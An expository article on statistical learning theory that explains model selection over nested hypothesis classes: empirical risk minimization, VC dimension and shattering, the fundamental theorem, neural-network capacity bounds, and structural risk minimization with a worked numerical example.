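# Model selection over nested hypothesis classes: VC dimension, description length and effective parameter count

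## What is chosen when a model is selected from a nested sequence?

Model selection in statistics and machine learning means choosing how rich a set of candidate explanations to fit to data, such as whether to draw a straight line or a parabola through measurements, or how many units to put in a neural network. Often the candidate sets form a nested sequence, in which every set contains the one before. For example, the set of parabolas contains the straight lines if we count a line as a parabola with no curvature. The larger sets always fit the data in hand at least as well, but they do not always predict new data better. Most methods therefore add a penalty for complexity to the measure of fit, and they differ in how they define complexity. The most obvious measure, the number of adjustable parameters in a formula, is badly wrong in some cases.

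### Curves, classes and risk

*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) uses the example of an experimenter who weighs n objects and measures the force needed to pull each one across a rough surface. The data are n pairs (x_i, y_i) of weight and force, and the aim is a rule that predicts the force for a new object from its weight.

A hypothesis h is one such rule, here one curve. A hypothesis class is a set of hypotheses from which a fitting procedure picks one. Let H_k be the class of all polynomials of degree at most k. Then H_1 contains the straight lines, H_2 adds the parabolas, and H_1 ⊂ H_2 ⊂ H_3 ⊂ …. A member of H_k has p = k + 1 coefficients. Statisticians usually call the whole class a "model", while machine learning researchers use the word for the single fitted rule. Because of this clash, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*,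 uses "hypothesis" for the single rule.

A loss function puts a number on each mistake. For curves the usual choice is the squared error, (y − h(x))². The risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a new pair, and its training error is its average loss on the sample:

R(h) = E[(y − h(x))²],  R_n(h) = (1/n) Σ (y_i − h(x_i))².

Nobody can compute the risk, because it depends on the unknown distribution that generates the pairs. The training error can be computed. To relate it to the risk, the standard theory assumes that the n pairs and all future pairs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It assumes nothing else about that distribution, but this is already a strong assumption. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out, it is safe for handwritten digits collected from many writers but quite wrong for drug discovery, where chemists choose by hand which compounds to test.

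Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the hypothesis in a class with the lowest training error. ĥ_k denotes the hypothesis that ERM picks from H_k. With polynomials and squared error, ERM is ordinary least squares. Vapnik noted in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* that maximum likelihood is also ERM, with the negative log-probability of each observation as the loss.

### Why training error cannot choose the class

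ERM works within one class. Using it across nested classes, by fitting every degree and keeping the one with the lowest training error, fails because every hypothesis in H_k is also in H_{k+1}. The minimum training error over H_{k+1} therefore can't be higher than the minimum over H_k, whatever the data are. With ten objects of different weights, some polynomial of degree nine passes through all ten points and has zero training error, even if the true relation is a straight line and the rest is measurement error. *Model selection and minimax estimation in generalized linear models* (Abramovich and Grinshtein, 2014) shows that the same thing happens in regression with many predictors, where choosing by likelihood alone leads to the largest available model.

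For a single curve fixed before the measurements are taken, the training error is an unbiased estimate of the risk and converges to it as n grows, by the law of large numbers. But ĥ_k is chosen because it fits this sample best, so its low training error is partly due to chance. A richer class contains more curves that could fit the sample well by chance.

Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) show the gap in a simulation in *Model Selection Techniques*. They generated series of 100 to 3,000 values, in which each value depends on the previous three plus noise. They then fitted autoregressions of order k, which predict the next value from the last k values, for every k up to 15, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. In-sample loss fell steadily up to order 15, while loss on an independent series from the same process was lowest at order 3. The values in a time series aren't independent draws,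 so the setting differs slightly from the one above, but the problem with training error is the same.

### Approximation error and estimation error

The risk of the fitted curve splits into two parts:

R(ĥ_k) = min R(h) over H_k + [R(ĥ_k) − min R(h) over H_k].

The first part is the approximation error, the risk of the best hypothesis in the class. The second is the estimation error, the excess that comes from having to find a good hypothesis with only n observations. (Many authors also subtract the risk of the best rule of any kind from the first part. That quantity doesn't depend on k, so the comparison between classes comes out the same.)

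The approximation error can't rise with k, by the argument already given for training error, but the estimation error usually does. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) gives the expected estimation error of least squares as about σ²D/n, where n is the number of measurements, the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, and the class is a vector space of dimension D. For polynomials, D is k + 1. If σ² = 1 and n = 100, each further coefficient adds about 0.01 to the risk, so moving from cubics to quartics helps only if the best quartic's risk is more than 0.01 below the best cubic's. With 10,000 measurements, each coefficient adds only about 0.0001, so a much smaller improvement is enough to justify the move.

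The best class depends on the amount of data as well as on the process that generated it. Ding and colleagues simulated data from a process that no finite-order autoregression describes exactly, and found that the order that predicted best increased as the series got longer.

Birgé worked out this trade-off for histograms in *The Brouwer Lecture 2005* (2006). Suppose n observations lie between 0 and 1, and we estimate their probability density with D + 1 bins of equal width. (Equal-width histograms with two and three bins are not nested, but doubling the number of bins each time gives a nested sequence.) The expected squared distance between the histogram and the true density is an approximation term, which shrinks as the bins get narrower, plus an estimation term of at most D/n. If the density's slope is never steeper than 1, the approximation term is at most 1/(D + 1)², and a good compromise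 is about n^(1/3) bins, which is 10 for a thousand observations and 100 for a million. This calculation uses the slope of the true density, which is unknown. Birgé calls the choice that makes the best compromise for the true density an "oracle", and a selection procedure is good if it does nearly as well using the data alone.

The estimation error is less certain to rise than the approximation error is to fall. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, say only that one "should expect" this rise, and they have reason to be careful because large neural networks can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well.

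### Fit plus penalty

Nearly all the methods that follow from this picture have one form. Fit ĥ_k in every class, then choose the k that minimises

R_n(ĥ_k) + penalty(k, n).

The penalty grows with k to offset the automatic fall in training error, and for a fixed k it usually shrinks as n grows. When the hypotheses are probability distributions, the negative log-likelihood of the whole sample replaces the training error. On that scale, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses the penalty p and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses (p/2) ln n.

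The ideal penalty is R(ĥ_k) − R_n(ĥ_k), the amount by which the training error understates the risk of the fitted hypothesis. Adding it to the training error would give the risk itself. It can't be computed because the risk is unknown, but Arlot and Celisse use it to classify practical methods. AIC is designed to approximate its expected value. Structural risk minimization (SRM), the method of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, uses an upper bound on the largest gap between risk and training error over the class. That gap is at least as large as the one for ĥ_k, so SRM is safer but often penalises more than necessary. A third option is to use no penalty and measure the error of each ĥ_k on held-out data.

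None of this works if the analyst chooses the sequence after looking at the data. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, define the problem with classes fixed in advance. Otherwise the analyst could take the degree-nine curve that passes through all ten points, make it the only member of H_1, and get a perfect fit at the lowest penalty. A class with one member is simple, but the guarantee fails here because the analyst used the data to choose that member.

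### Two steps, two aims

Selecting a model from a nested sequence thus involves choosing a class and then a hypothesis in it, although the computation has to fit a hypothesis in every class before it can compare the classes. Once k is settled, choosing the hypothesis is routine. But risk is defined for individual hypotheses rather than classes, so "the best class" needs a definition, and two are in common use.

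If the aim is prediction, the best class is the one whose fitted hypothesis has the lowest risk at the present sample size, whether or not the class contains the truth. If the aim is identification, the best class is the smallest one that contains the truth, and a good procedure is consistent, meaning that the probability of it selecting that class tends to one as the sample size n grows. Identification only makes sense if some class in the sequence contains the truth. For example, if force depends on weight through a function that isn't a polynomial, there is no true degree to find, but some degree still predicts best.

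Even when the true model is among the candidates, identifying it and predicting well can require different choices. In another simulation, Ding and colleagues set the true order to 10. Order 10 predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 values but not with 100 or 500, because estimating so many coefficients from so few values added more error than the extra terms removed.

Arlot and Celisse report that Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no regression procedure can both identify the true class consistently and achieve the best possible worst-case rate of prediction error. AIC is designed for prediction and BIC for identification, so which is better depends on the aim. A class selected for prediction may have beaten several close rivals by luck. This does not harm the forecasts, but it makes the selected class a poor guide to how the data arose.

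### Subspaces, subsets and other nestings

In linear models, people often call the smaller classes subspaces, and the term is exact. A linear model predicts y from a weighted sum of predictors, and a submodel sets some of the weights to zero. Adding two such weight vectors, or scaling one, keeps those weights at zero, so the set is a linear subspace. Likewise, the polynomial class H_2 is the subspace of H_3 where the coefficient of x³ is zero.

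The classes in a nested sequence are subsets of one another, but they need not be subspaces. For example, the set of weight vectors of length at most 1 lies inside the set of those of length at most 2, but it is not a subspace, because two of its vectors can add up to a vector of length 2. *Learning the Hypotheses Space from data* (2020) uses "subspaces" loosely, for subsets of any kind. The difference matters for penalties. A proper subspace has a smaller dimension than the space around it, so a penalty on the number of free coefficients, p, distinguishes the two. Such a penalty can't distinguish the vectors of length at most 1 from those of length at most 2, because p is the same for both sets.

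Nestings of this second kind are common. Vapnik gives three nestings for neural networks. The first adds hidden units, which does change the parameter count. The second keeps the architecture fixed and bounds the length of the weight vector w. In practice, this means minimising training error plus α‖w‖² (weight decay), where a larger α gives a smaller class. The third smooths the inputs to the network, and less smoothing gives a larger class.

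He also tested networks on handwritten digits from US mail, with 9,709 images for training and 2,007 for testing. A five-layer network trained by plain ERM got 5.1% of the test images wrong. The same architecture got 4.1% wrong with a special form of weight decay and 3.95% with smoothed inputs. Neither method removed any parameters. The improvement is only about twenty images on one test set, so this is modest evidence.

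Decision trees classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. They are nested by depth because a deeper tree can reproduce any shallower one by assigning the same class to both sides of each extra question.

Variable selection produces a nested sequence only if the predictors are put in order. With 20 candidate predictors there are 2^20 subsets, a little over a million, and the model that uses only the first predictor neither contains nor is contained in the model that uses only the second. If predictor j may enter only when predictor j − 1 is already in, a scheme that *Model selection in regression under structural constraints* (2012) calls ordered variable selection, there are 21 models and each contains the one before. Polynomial terms have a natural order, by degree. For most sets of predictors someone has to choose the order, and a bad choice can force a model to include a dozen useless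 variables before a good one.

The classes can be nested without ordering the predictors if the k-th class contains every rule that uses at most k of them. This class is a union of many subspaces and is much richer than its k coefficients suggest, because both the choice of predictors and their weights are fitted to the data. Abramovich and Grinshtein prove a risk bound for this problem with a penalty of order k ln(p/k) for models well short of the largest size, where p is the number of candidate predictors. The AIC penalty, which is k, is too small to meet the conditions of their theorem.

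The same k coefficients can call for different penalties, depending on how they came to be in the class. The main families of penalty measure different things. Penalties based on the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measure how many points a class can label in every possible way. AIC and BIC count parameters. Description-length penalties measure the length, in bits, of the message needed to send the data using the class. The effective number of parameters measures how sensitive the fitted values are to small changes in the observed outcomes.

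## What does VC dimension measure, and does it equal the number of parameters?

The VC dimension applies to classification with two labels, where a hypothesis is a rule that labels each point x as 0 or 1 (some authors write −1 and +1). The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the probability of misclassifying a new example. The VC dimension equals the number of parameters in the most familiar classes, but in general neither number determines the other.

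### Shattering

There are 2^n ways to label n points with 0 and 1. A class H shatters the points if its hypotheses produce all 2^n labelings. The VC dimension d of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters sets of every size.

A half-plane rule draws a straight line across the plane and labels one side 1 and the other side 0. Half-planes shatter three points at the corners of a triangle. A line that misses the triangle gives all three points the same label, which covers two of the eight labelings, and a line that cuts off one corner gives the other six. Half-planes cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from those three. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, because the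 diagonals cross. Half-planes therefore have d = 3.

Half-planes can't shatter every set of three points, though. If the points lie on one line, no half-plane contains the outer two without the middle one. Burges (1998) points out in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* that a class needs to shatter only one set of d points to have a VC dimension of at least d.

*Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 1999) credits Dudley with a theorem that gives the VC dimension d for many classes. Let F be a vector space of functions, meaning that sums and multiples of functions in F are also in F. If each f in F defines a classifier that labels x with 1 wherever f(x) > 0, then d for this class of classifiers equals the dimension of F.

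Suppose F has dimension D. To see why d can't be larger than D, take any D + 1 points. As f varies, the list of values f(x_1), …, f(x_{D+1}) covers at most D dimensions of a (D + 1)-dimensional space. So there are numbers c_i, not all zero, with Σ c_i f(x_i) = 0 for every f in F, and we can choose their signs so that at least one is positive. No f in F can assign the label 1 exactly where c_i > 0, because that would make the sum positive. Nor can d be smaller than D, because F contains D independent functions, so there are D points at which we can set the values of f freely, and F shatters those points.

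The functions a + bx + cy define half-planes and form a space of dimension d = 3. Conics (ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas) add the terms x², xy and y², so d = 6. Cubics add four more terms, so d = 10. In all three cases, d is the number of coefficients in the formula.

### From infinitely many rules to finitely many labelings

The growth function Π_H(n) is the largest number of different labelings that H produces on any n points. It equals 2^n up to n = d and is less than 2^n for larger n. For half-planes, Anthony and Bartlett's formula gives n² − n + 2, which is 8 for three points and 14 for four. The two labelings missing for four points are those that separate one diagonal pair from the other. For a hundred points, the formula gives 9,902 out of about 10^30 conceivable labelings.

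The same slowdown happens in every class of finite VC dimension. The Sauer–Shelah lemma states that

Π_H(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d ≥ 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n points. So the growth function is either 2^n for every n or at most a polynomial of degree d, with nothing in between. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, traces a version of this result to a three-page paper that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published without proofs in 1968. Sauer's bound of 1972 is the best possible.

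To prove this, we represent each labeling of the n points by the set of points it labels 1. We go through the points one at a time, deleting the point from every set that contains it unless the resulting set is already in the collection, and repeat until nothing changes. The number of sets stays the same. At the end, every subset of a set in the collection is also in the collection, so the collection shatters each of its members. Since the deletions never create a newly shattered set, no member has more than d points. The collection is therefore no larger than the number of subsets with at most d points, which is the sum above.

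VC dimension matters because it affects how reliably training error estimates risk. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that training error differs from risk by more than ε by 2 exp(−2nε²). For M hypotheses, the union bound multiplies this limit by M to bound the probability that at least one differs by more than ε, so it is useless when M is infinite.

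Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, got round the problem by imagining a second sample of n examples. Suppose some hypothesis has a training error more than ε away from its risk. If n is at least 2/ε², there is at least an even chance that its error rates on the two samples differ by ε/2 or more. Those two error rates depend only on how the hypothesis labels the 2n points. Hypotheses that agree on all 2n points therefore count as one, which leaves at most Π_H(2n) cases. In each case, every way of splitting the 2n examples into two halves is equally likely, and the chance of a split that puts the error rates ε/2 apart is at most 2 exp(−ε²n/8). The union bound now works, and it gives

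P(|R_n(h) − R(h)| > ε for some h in H) ≤ 4 Π_H(2n) exp(−ε²n/8).

If d is finite, the growth function is at most polynomial in n and the exponential wins. The training errors of all the hypotheses in H then approach their risks together, which is called uniform convergence. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives an error of order √((d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n). A finer argument removes the factor log(n/d), so that with probability at least 1 − δ every training error in the class is within about

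√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

of the risk, up to a constant factor.

Sterkenburg derives a guarantee for ERM from this. If every hypothesis's training error is within ε of its risk, then the fitted hypothesis's risk is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class, whose training error is at most its own risk plus ε. The estimation error is therefore at most 2ε.

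Burges gives a version of the bound with explicit constants in ε. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the risk of every half-plane is at most about 0.06 above its training error. With the same sample size and δ, ε exceeds 1 for a class with d above roughly 3,700, and the bound is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1.

### The fundamental theorem

Finite VC dimension turns out to be necessary as well as sufficient. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, as Sterkenburg states it, is that four properties of a class H are equivalent:

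- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has uniform convergence.
- ERM learns H, meaning that with enough data its estimation error is below any chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Some method learns H.

The theorem also has a quantitative form, in which the number of examples needed lies between two constant multiples of (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

When d is infinite, every learning method fails, not only ERM. Suppose H shatters some set of 2n points, and the examples are drawn from those points with equal probability. A sample of size n reveals the labels of at most half of them. Every labeling of the rest is still consistent with some hypothesis in H, so for at least one of those labelings, a given method does no better than guessing on the unseen points. If d is infinite, such a set exists for every n, so no amount of data is enough.

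The theorem assumes independent draws, two labels and 0–1 loss, and it requires a single sample size that works for all distributions. Covering all distributions makes the guarantee very general but also pessimistic. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new point the label of the closest training point, can fit any labeling of any number of distinct points, so it has infinite VC dimension. Burges notes that it can still perform well. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all distributions, but a method without one may still do well on the particular distribution it is used on.

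The guarantee is also about the method. Sterkenburg warns that it holds before anyone draws the sample, and that it does not give the probability that a particular hypothesis, once selected, is good.

### One parameter, infinite VC dimension

The VC dimension d does not always equal the number of parameters p, but van Erven (2024), in *Machine Learning Theory 2024 Lecture 7*, lists linear predictors and axis-aligned rectangles among the classes where it does. A rectangle in the plane has four parameters, one for each side. Rectangles can pick out any subset of four points arranged in a diamond. They can't pick out every subset of any five points, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points must also contain the rest, so d = 4.

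The standard counterexample, which Burges credits to Levin and Denker, has a single parameter α. Label x with +1 if sin(αx) > 0 and with −1 otherwise. To shatter n points, place them at x_i = 10^(−i), that is at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Given any labels, choose

α = π(1 + Σ 10^i), where the sum runs over the points labeled −1.

For three points with the labels −1, +1 and −1, α = π(1 + 10 + 1000) = 1011π, and the three values of αx are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. The sine repeats every 2π, so these are equivalent to 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π. The sines of these values are negative, positive and negative, matching the labels.

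MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives the full general proof, which follows the same pattern. Multiplying α by 10^(−j) turns the terms for i > j into even multiples of π, which don't affect the sine. The terms for i < j, together with the leading 1, add up to a positive amount smaller than π. The term for j adds exactly π if the j-th label is −1 and nothing if it is +1, so the sine has the same sign as the label. This construction works for any n, so d is infinite.

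The construction writes the labels into the decimal digits of α/π. A real number has unlimited digits, so one parameter can hold any amount of information. Limiting the precision of α removes the problem. If a computer stores α in 32 bits, the class has at most 2^32 rules and can shatter at most 32 points. Limiting the size of α has a similar effect. If x lies between 0 and 1 and α may not exceed A, the sign at each point changes at most A/π times as α varies, so the number of labelings of n points grows only in proportion to n, and d grows only like log A.

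The sine class also can't fit every labelling of every set of points. Burges shows that it fails on four equally spaced points, x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the labels +1, +1, −1, +1. The first two labels require α to lie between 0 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π. The third requires it to be at least π/3, which makes sin(4α) negative and contradicts the fourth label. An infinite VC dimension means that for every size, some set of that size is shattered, and here those sets consist of points crowded towards zero.

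### Many parameters, little capacity

The opposite mismatch, more parameters than the VC dimension d, is easier to produce. Replacing the slope w in a formula with a sum u + v adds a parameter but doesn't change the set of rules the formula can express. The same happens on a larger scale in a neural network with two inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, where each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The network has 401 parameters, but d is still 3, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so the network can only separate points with a straight line.

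Even for half-planes, the number of parameters depends on the formula. Using the coefficients a, b and c gives three parameters. Using the line's angle and its signed distance from the origin gives two, with the angle running through the full circle to specify which side gets the label 1. In principle one is enough, because we can interleave the digits of several real numbers into a single real number and recover them all from it.

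Redescribing the rules in a class can change p but not d, because shattering depends only on which rules the class contains. Sterkenburg makes this point in reply to the objection that the sine class, with its one parameter, is obviously simple. He holds that there are several reasonable notions of simplicity, and that the sine class is as complex as a class can be when measured by how many patterns of data it can fit. He allows, however, that redescribing the data points can change d. For example, if we record only the x-coordinate of points in the plane, half-planes reduce to rays pointing left or right, and d drops from 3 to 2.

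I would not conclude from this that counting parameters is pointless.

 It becomes informative once there are limits on how the parameters enter the formula, and neural networks are the main example.

### Neural networks

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks whose units apply a piecewise linear function to a weighted sum of their inputs. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x). Let W be the number of weights and biases (p in this report) and L the number of layers. The largest VC dimension such a network can have lies between constant multiples of W·L·log(W/L) and W·L·log W. These bounds agree up to a constant unless L is nearly as large as W. For a million parameters in ten layers, W·L·log₂ W is about 200 million, so d can be far larger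 than p.

Depth matters because extra layers can extract more digits from each weight. In the proof of the lower bound, each of many weights stores a string of bits in its binary expansion. An input specifies one weight and one position in its string. The first layer selects the weight, the later layers extract its bits a few at a time, and the network outputs the bit at the specified position. Since the stored bits can be anything, the network shatters the set of all such inputs. The sine class uses a similar trick, but a finite network can extract only a limited number of bits from each weight, about L·log(W/L) by the same paper's calculation.

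The VC dimension also depends on the type of unit. With units that output only a few constant values, the largest VC dimension is of order W log W, whatever the depth. With piecewise polynomial units, it is at most of order W·L² + W·L·log W. Koiran and Sontag earlier showed that networks with continuous activation functions can have a VC dimension of at least the square of the number of weights. In the upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues for piecewise linear networks, weights near the input contribute more than weights near the output because more layers come after them.

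For ReLU networks of fixed depth, d is roughly proportional to p, up to a logarithmic factor. Van Erven concludes that the theory requires many more examples than parameters, although in practice networks often have many more parameters than examples.

### The size of the weights

A network's capacity can also be measured by the size of its weights. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, showed that if a network with small weights has a small squared error on the training set, its performance on new data depends on the size of the weights rather than their number.

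VC dimension depends only on the sign of the network's output, so outputs of 0.001 and 1 count the same. Bartlett's argument uses a stricter notion. A class of real-valued functions γ-shatters a set of points if we can fix a reference level r_i for each point such that, for every labeling, some function in the class is at least γ above r_i at each point labeled +1 and at least γ below r_i at each point labeled −1. The size of the largest such set is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. The output of a network with small weights changes slowly, so it can't go from well above the reference level to well below it between nearby points.

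The conference version of the paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, considers two-layer networks with any number of hidden units but a limit on the size of the weights. This class has infinite VC dimension but finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale γ > 0. If the magnitudes of the weights into each unit sum to at most A and the inputs are bounded, the fat-shattering dimension is at most of order A⁶(log N)/γ⁴, ignoring further logarithms, where N is the number of inputs.

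For such networks, the 1998 paper bounds the probability of misclassifying a new example by an error estimate from the training set plus a term of order

A³ √((log N)/n).

The number of hidden units does not appear. The error estimate is stricter than the ordinary training error, because it also counts examples that the network gets right by less than the margin γ. The lower bounds of VC theory therefore don't apply to this result, since they cover methods that use only the number of mistakes. Van Erven explains that a tiny change in the weights can flip a prediction when only the sign counts, but does no harm when the network is right by a clear margin, and the problem then behaves like regression.

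Even so, the bound is useful only when A is small. If we ignore constants and the remaining logarithms, then with N = 784 inputs and n = 60,000 examples the second term is about 0.08 for A = 2. For A = 10 it is more than 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Bartlett offered the result as a possible explanation of why large networks predict well, but it can't be the whole explanation for networks with larger weights. It does give a reason to use weight decay, because choosing A to minimise the bound amounts to adding a penalty on weight size to the training error.

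## How does structural risk minimization choose a class?

The VC bound covers one class at a time, but choosing among classes requires a bound that holds for all of them at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis based SRM on such a bound in 1974. Lugosi and Nobel (1999), in *Adaptive Model Selection Using Empirical Complexities*, list SRM among the earliest uses of complexity penalties, alongside work by Mallows, Akaike and Schwarz in the same decade.

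### Dividing up the failure probability

Let d_k be the VC dimension of H_k, and let ε_k(n, δ) be the gap that the VC bound allows. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, |R_n(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε_k(n, δ) for every h in H_k, where

ε_k(n, δ) = C √((d_k + log(1/δ))/n)

and C is a constant.

Each of these bounds can fail with probability up to δ. With δ = 0.05 and a hundred classes, the failure probabilities can add up to 5, so the union bound can't guarantee that all hundred hold. SRM gets round this by rationing the failures. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each class a weight w(k), where the weights add up to at most 1, and then uses the bound for H_k with w(k)δ in place of δ. The probability that any of the bounds fails is now at most Σ w(k)δ ≤ δ, even if there are infinitely many classes. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every k and every h in H_k,

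|R_n(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε_k(n, w(k)δ) = C √((d_k + log(1/w(k)) + log(1/δ))/n).

A small weight loosens the bound only slightly, because it enters through its logarithm. With N classes, the analyst can give each a weight of 1/N, which adds log N to the numerator for every class. An infinite sequence can't have equal weights, and *Understanding Machine Learning* suggests 2^(−k) or 6/(π²k²). For the hundredth class, log(1/w(k)) is about 69 with the first choice and just under 10 with the second. When d_k = k and the weights are 6/(π²k²), the same book shows that to get within ε of a hypothesis in H_k, SRM needs at most on the order of log(2k)/ε² more examples than a method that uses H_k from the start.

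An analyst who expects a certain class to contain a good rule can give it a larger weight. The bound holds whether or not the expectation is right, as long as the weights don't depend on the sample. (If every class contains a single hypothesis, the weights are all that distinguishes the penalties, and they can come from code lengths, which is how compression bounds for neural networks work.)

### The rule and the oracle inequality

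SRM first fits ĥ_k by ERM in every class. It then picks the class k̂ that minimises

R_n(ĥ_k) + ε_k(n, w(k)δ).

Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Model selection and structural risk minimization*, proves that the result is nearly as good as if the best class had been known. Let ĥ be the hypothesis that SRM selects, take any class H_k in the sequence, and let h*_k be the hypothesis in H_k with the lowest risk. Writing ε_k for ε_k(n, w(k)δ), and assuming that all the bounds hold, we have:

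- R(ĥ) ≤ R_n(ĥ) + ε_k̂, by the bound for the selected class.
- R_n(ĥ) + ε_k̂ ≤ R_n(ĥ_k) + ε_k, because SRM chose k̂ to minimise this sum.
- R_n(ĥ_k) + ε_k ≤ R_n(h*_k) + ε_k, because ĥ_k has the lowest training error in H_k.
- R_n(h*_k) + ε_k ≤ R(h*_k) + 2ε_k, by the bound for H_k.

Since k was arbitrary, we can take the best one:

R(ĥ) ≤ min over k of [min R(h) over H_k + 2ε_k(n, w(k)δ)].

This bound is an oracle inequality. ERM in a single class has an estimation error of at most 2ε, so an oracle who knew which class minimized the right-hand side would get the same guarantee without the log(1/w(k)) term. If d_k grows in proportion to k and the weights fall like 1/k², that term quickly becomes negligible next to d_k as k grows.

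The first line of the oracle inequality's proof shows that the minimised sum is an upper bound on the risk of ĥ. The analyst can compute this bound, unlike the right-hand side of the oracle inequality, which contains unknown risks. The inequality doesn't imply that SRM finds the class with the lowest risk.

### A worked example

Suppose the classes are half-planes, conics and cubics, with d = 3, 6 and 10 by Dudley's theorem. Suppose also that ERM gives training errors of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.09, and take C = 1, δ = 0.05 and w(k) = 2^(−k). For conics, k = 2, so log(1/w(k)) is about 1.39, and log(1/δ) is about 3.00. With 1,000 examples, the penalty for conics is √((6 + 1.39 + 3.00)/1000), or about 0.102. The table gives the sum of training error and penalty for each class.

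| Class | d | Training error | Sum at n = 1,000 | Sum at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-planes | 3 | 0.15 | 0.232 | 0.176 |
| Conics | 6 | 0.10 | 0.202 | 0.132 |
| Cubics | 10 | 0.09 | 0.213 | 0.129 |

SRM chooses conics with 1,000 examples and cubics with 10,000. If the training errors stay the same as the sample grows, it switches at about 4,400 examples, where a drop of 0.01 in training error begins to outweigh the difference in penalty.

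The search would still be finite if the sequence continued through curves of every degree. With 1,000 examples, curves of degree seven (d = 36) have a penalty of about 0.209, so they would score worse than conics even with no training errors, as would curves of every higher degree.

(A similar illustration by Sterkenburg gives linear and quadratic separators VC dimensions of 4 and 5. The direct values are 3 and 6, though nothing in that argument depends on the difference.)

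The constant C = 1 is too generous, and a realistic one changes which class the rule selects. Latorre (2014), in *Complexity Regularization and Local Metric Entropy*, states the rule with the penalty √(32 d_k log(en)/n), taken from a textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. With 10,000 examples this penalty is 0.31 for half-planes and 0.57 for cubics, so the rule selects half-planes. It switches to conics at about 81,000 examples and to cubics at about 2.6 million. Bartlett and colleagues, in their paper on error estimation, derive the smaller penalty √((d_k log(2n) + log 4)/n) + √(2 log k/n), which selects conics at 10,000 examples, so the three versions of the rule select three different classes from the same training errors.

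Krishnamurthy finds this unsatisfying because proving a sharper bound changes the algorithm. I think the complaint is fair, since the size of the penalty depends partly on how good the available proofs are, even though its form comes from the theory.

The form of the penalty can also vary. A square-root penalty has the right order when even the best hypothesis makes many errors, but it is too large when some hypothesis fits almost perfectly. Vapnik's *Theory of learning* (2020) gives a version of SRM with the penalty √(e² + 4e R_n(h)), where e is of order (d_k + log(1/δ))/n. At zero training error, this penalty equals e. With d_k = 10, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, it is 0.013, compared with 0.114 for the square-root penalty without class weights. SRM with this penalty can therefore choose much richer classes on nearly noise-free problems.

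### What SRM can learn that ERM cannot

By the fundamental theorem, no method learns a class of infinite VC dimension with a single sample size that works for every distribution and every hypothesis in the class. SRM offers a weaker guarantee that can hold for such classes. A method nonuniformly learns H if, for every h in H and every ε and δ, there is a sample size n(ε, δ, h) above which the method's risk is at most R(h) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. The sample size may depend on h, the hypothesis used for comparison.

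The oracle inequality gives SRM this property. If h first appears in H_k, n need only be large enough that 2ε_k(n, w(k)δ) ≤ ε.

*Understanding Machine Learning* shows that some method nonuniformly learns H if and only if H is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. SRM learns any such union, which proves one direction. For the converse, suppose some method nonuniformly learns H, and fix ε = δ = 0.1. Let G_m be the set of every h in H for which m examples are enough at this ε and δ. The sets G_m cover H because each h needs only a finite number of examples. By the argument behind the fundamental theorem, m examples can't be enough for every labeling of 2m points, so G_m shatters no set of that size and its VC dimension is finite.

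The class of polynomial classifiers of all degrees has infinite VC dimension, but the class for each degree has finite VC dimension, so SRM learns the full class nonuniformly. SRM also learns the one-parameter sine class nonuniformly when x lies between 0 and 1, because capping α at 2, 4, 8 and so on gives a nested sequence of classes with finite d_k. Every class in this sequence has one parameter, and SRM in effect penalises the size of α.

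Even structural risk minimization can't handle the set of all classifiers on an infinite domain, since that set isn't a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. Analysts also can't use the guarantee to decide how many examples to collect, because nobody knows in advance which h is best. The computable bound on the risk of ĥ is more useful, since it applies to the sample already collected.

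ERM can't achieve even nonuniform learning on a class of infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg proves this with a noisy distribution that depends on n. For any hypothesis h°, the distribution is uniform over 2n points that the class shatters, and each label agrees with h° with probability 2/3, so h° has a risk of 1/3. In a sample of size n, about 61% of the examples are expected to be at points that occur only once, and about a third of those have labels that disagree with h°. ERM fits all of these wrong labels, because the class shatters the points and each of them has only one label in the sample. With probability above 1/45, the risk of the fitted hypothesis is at least 1/48 higher than that of h°. Neither bound depends on n, so no sample size is enough for h°.

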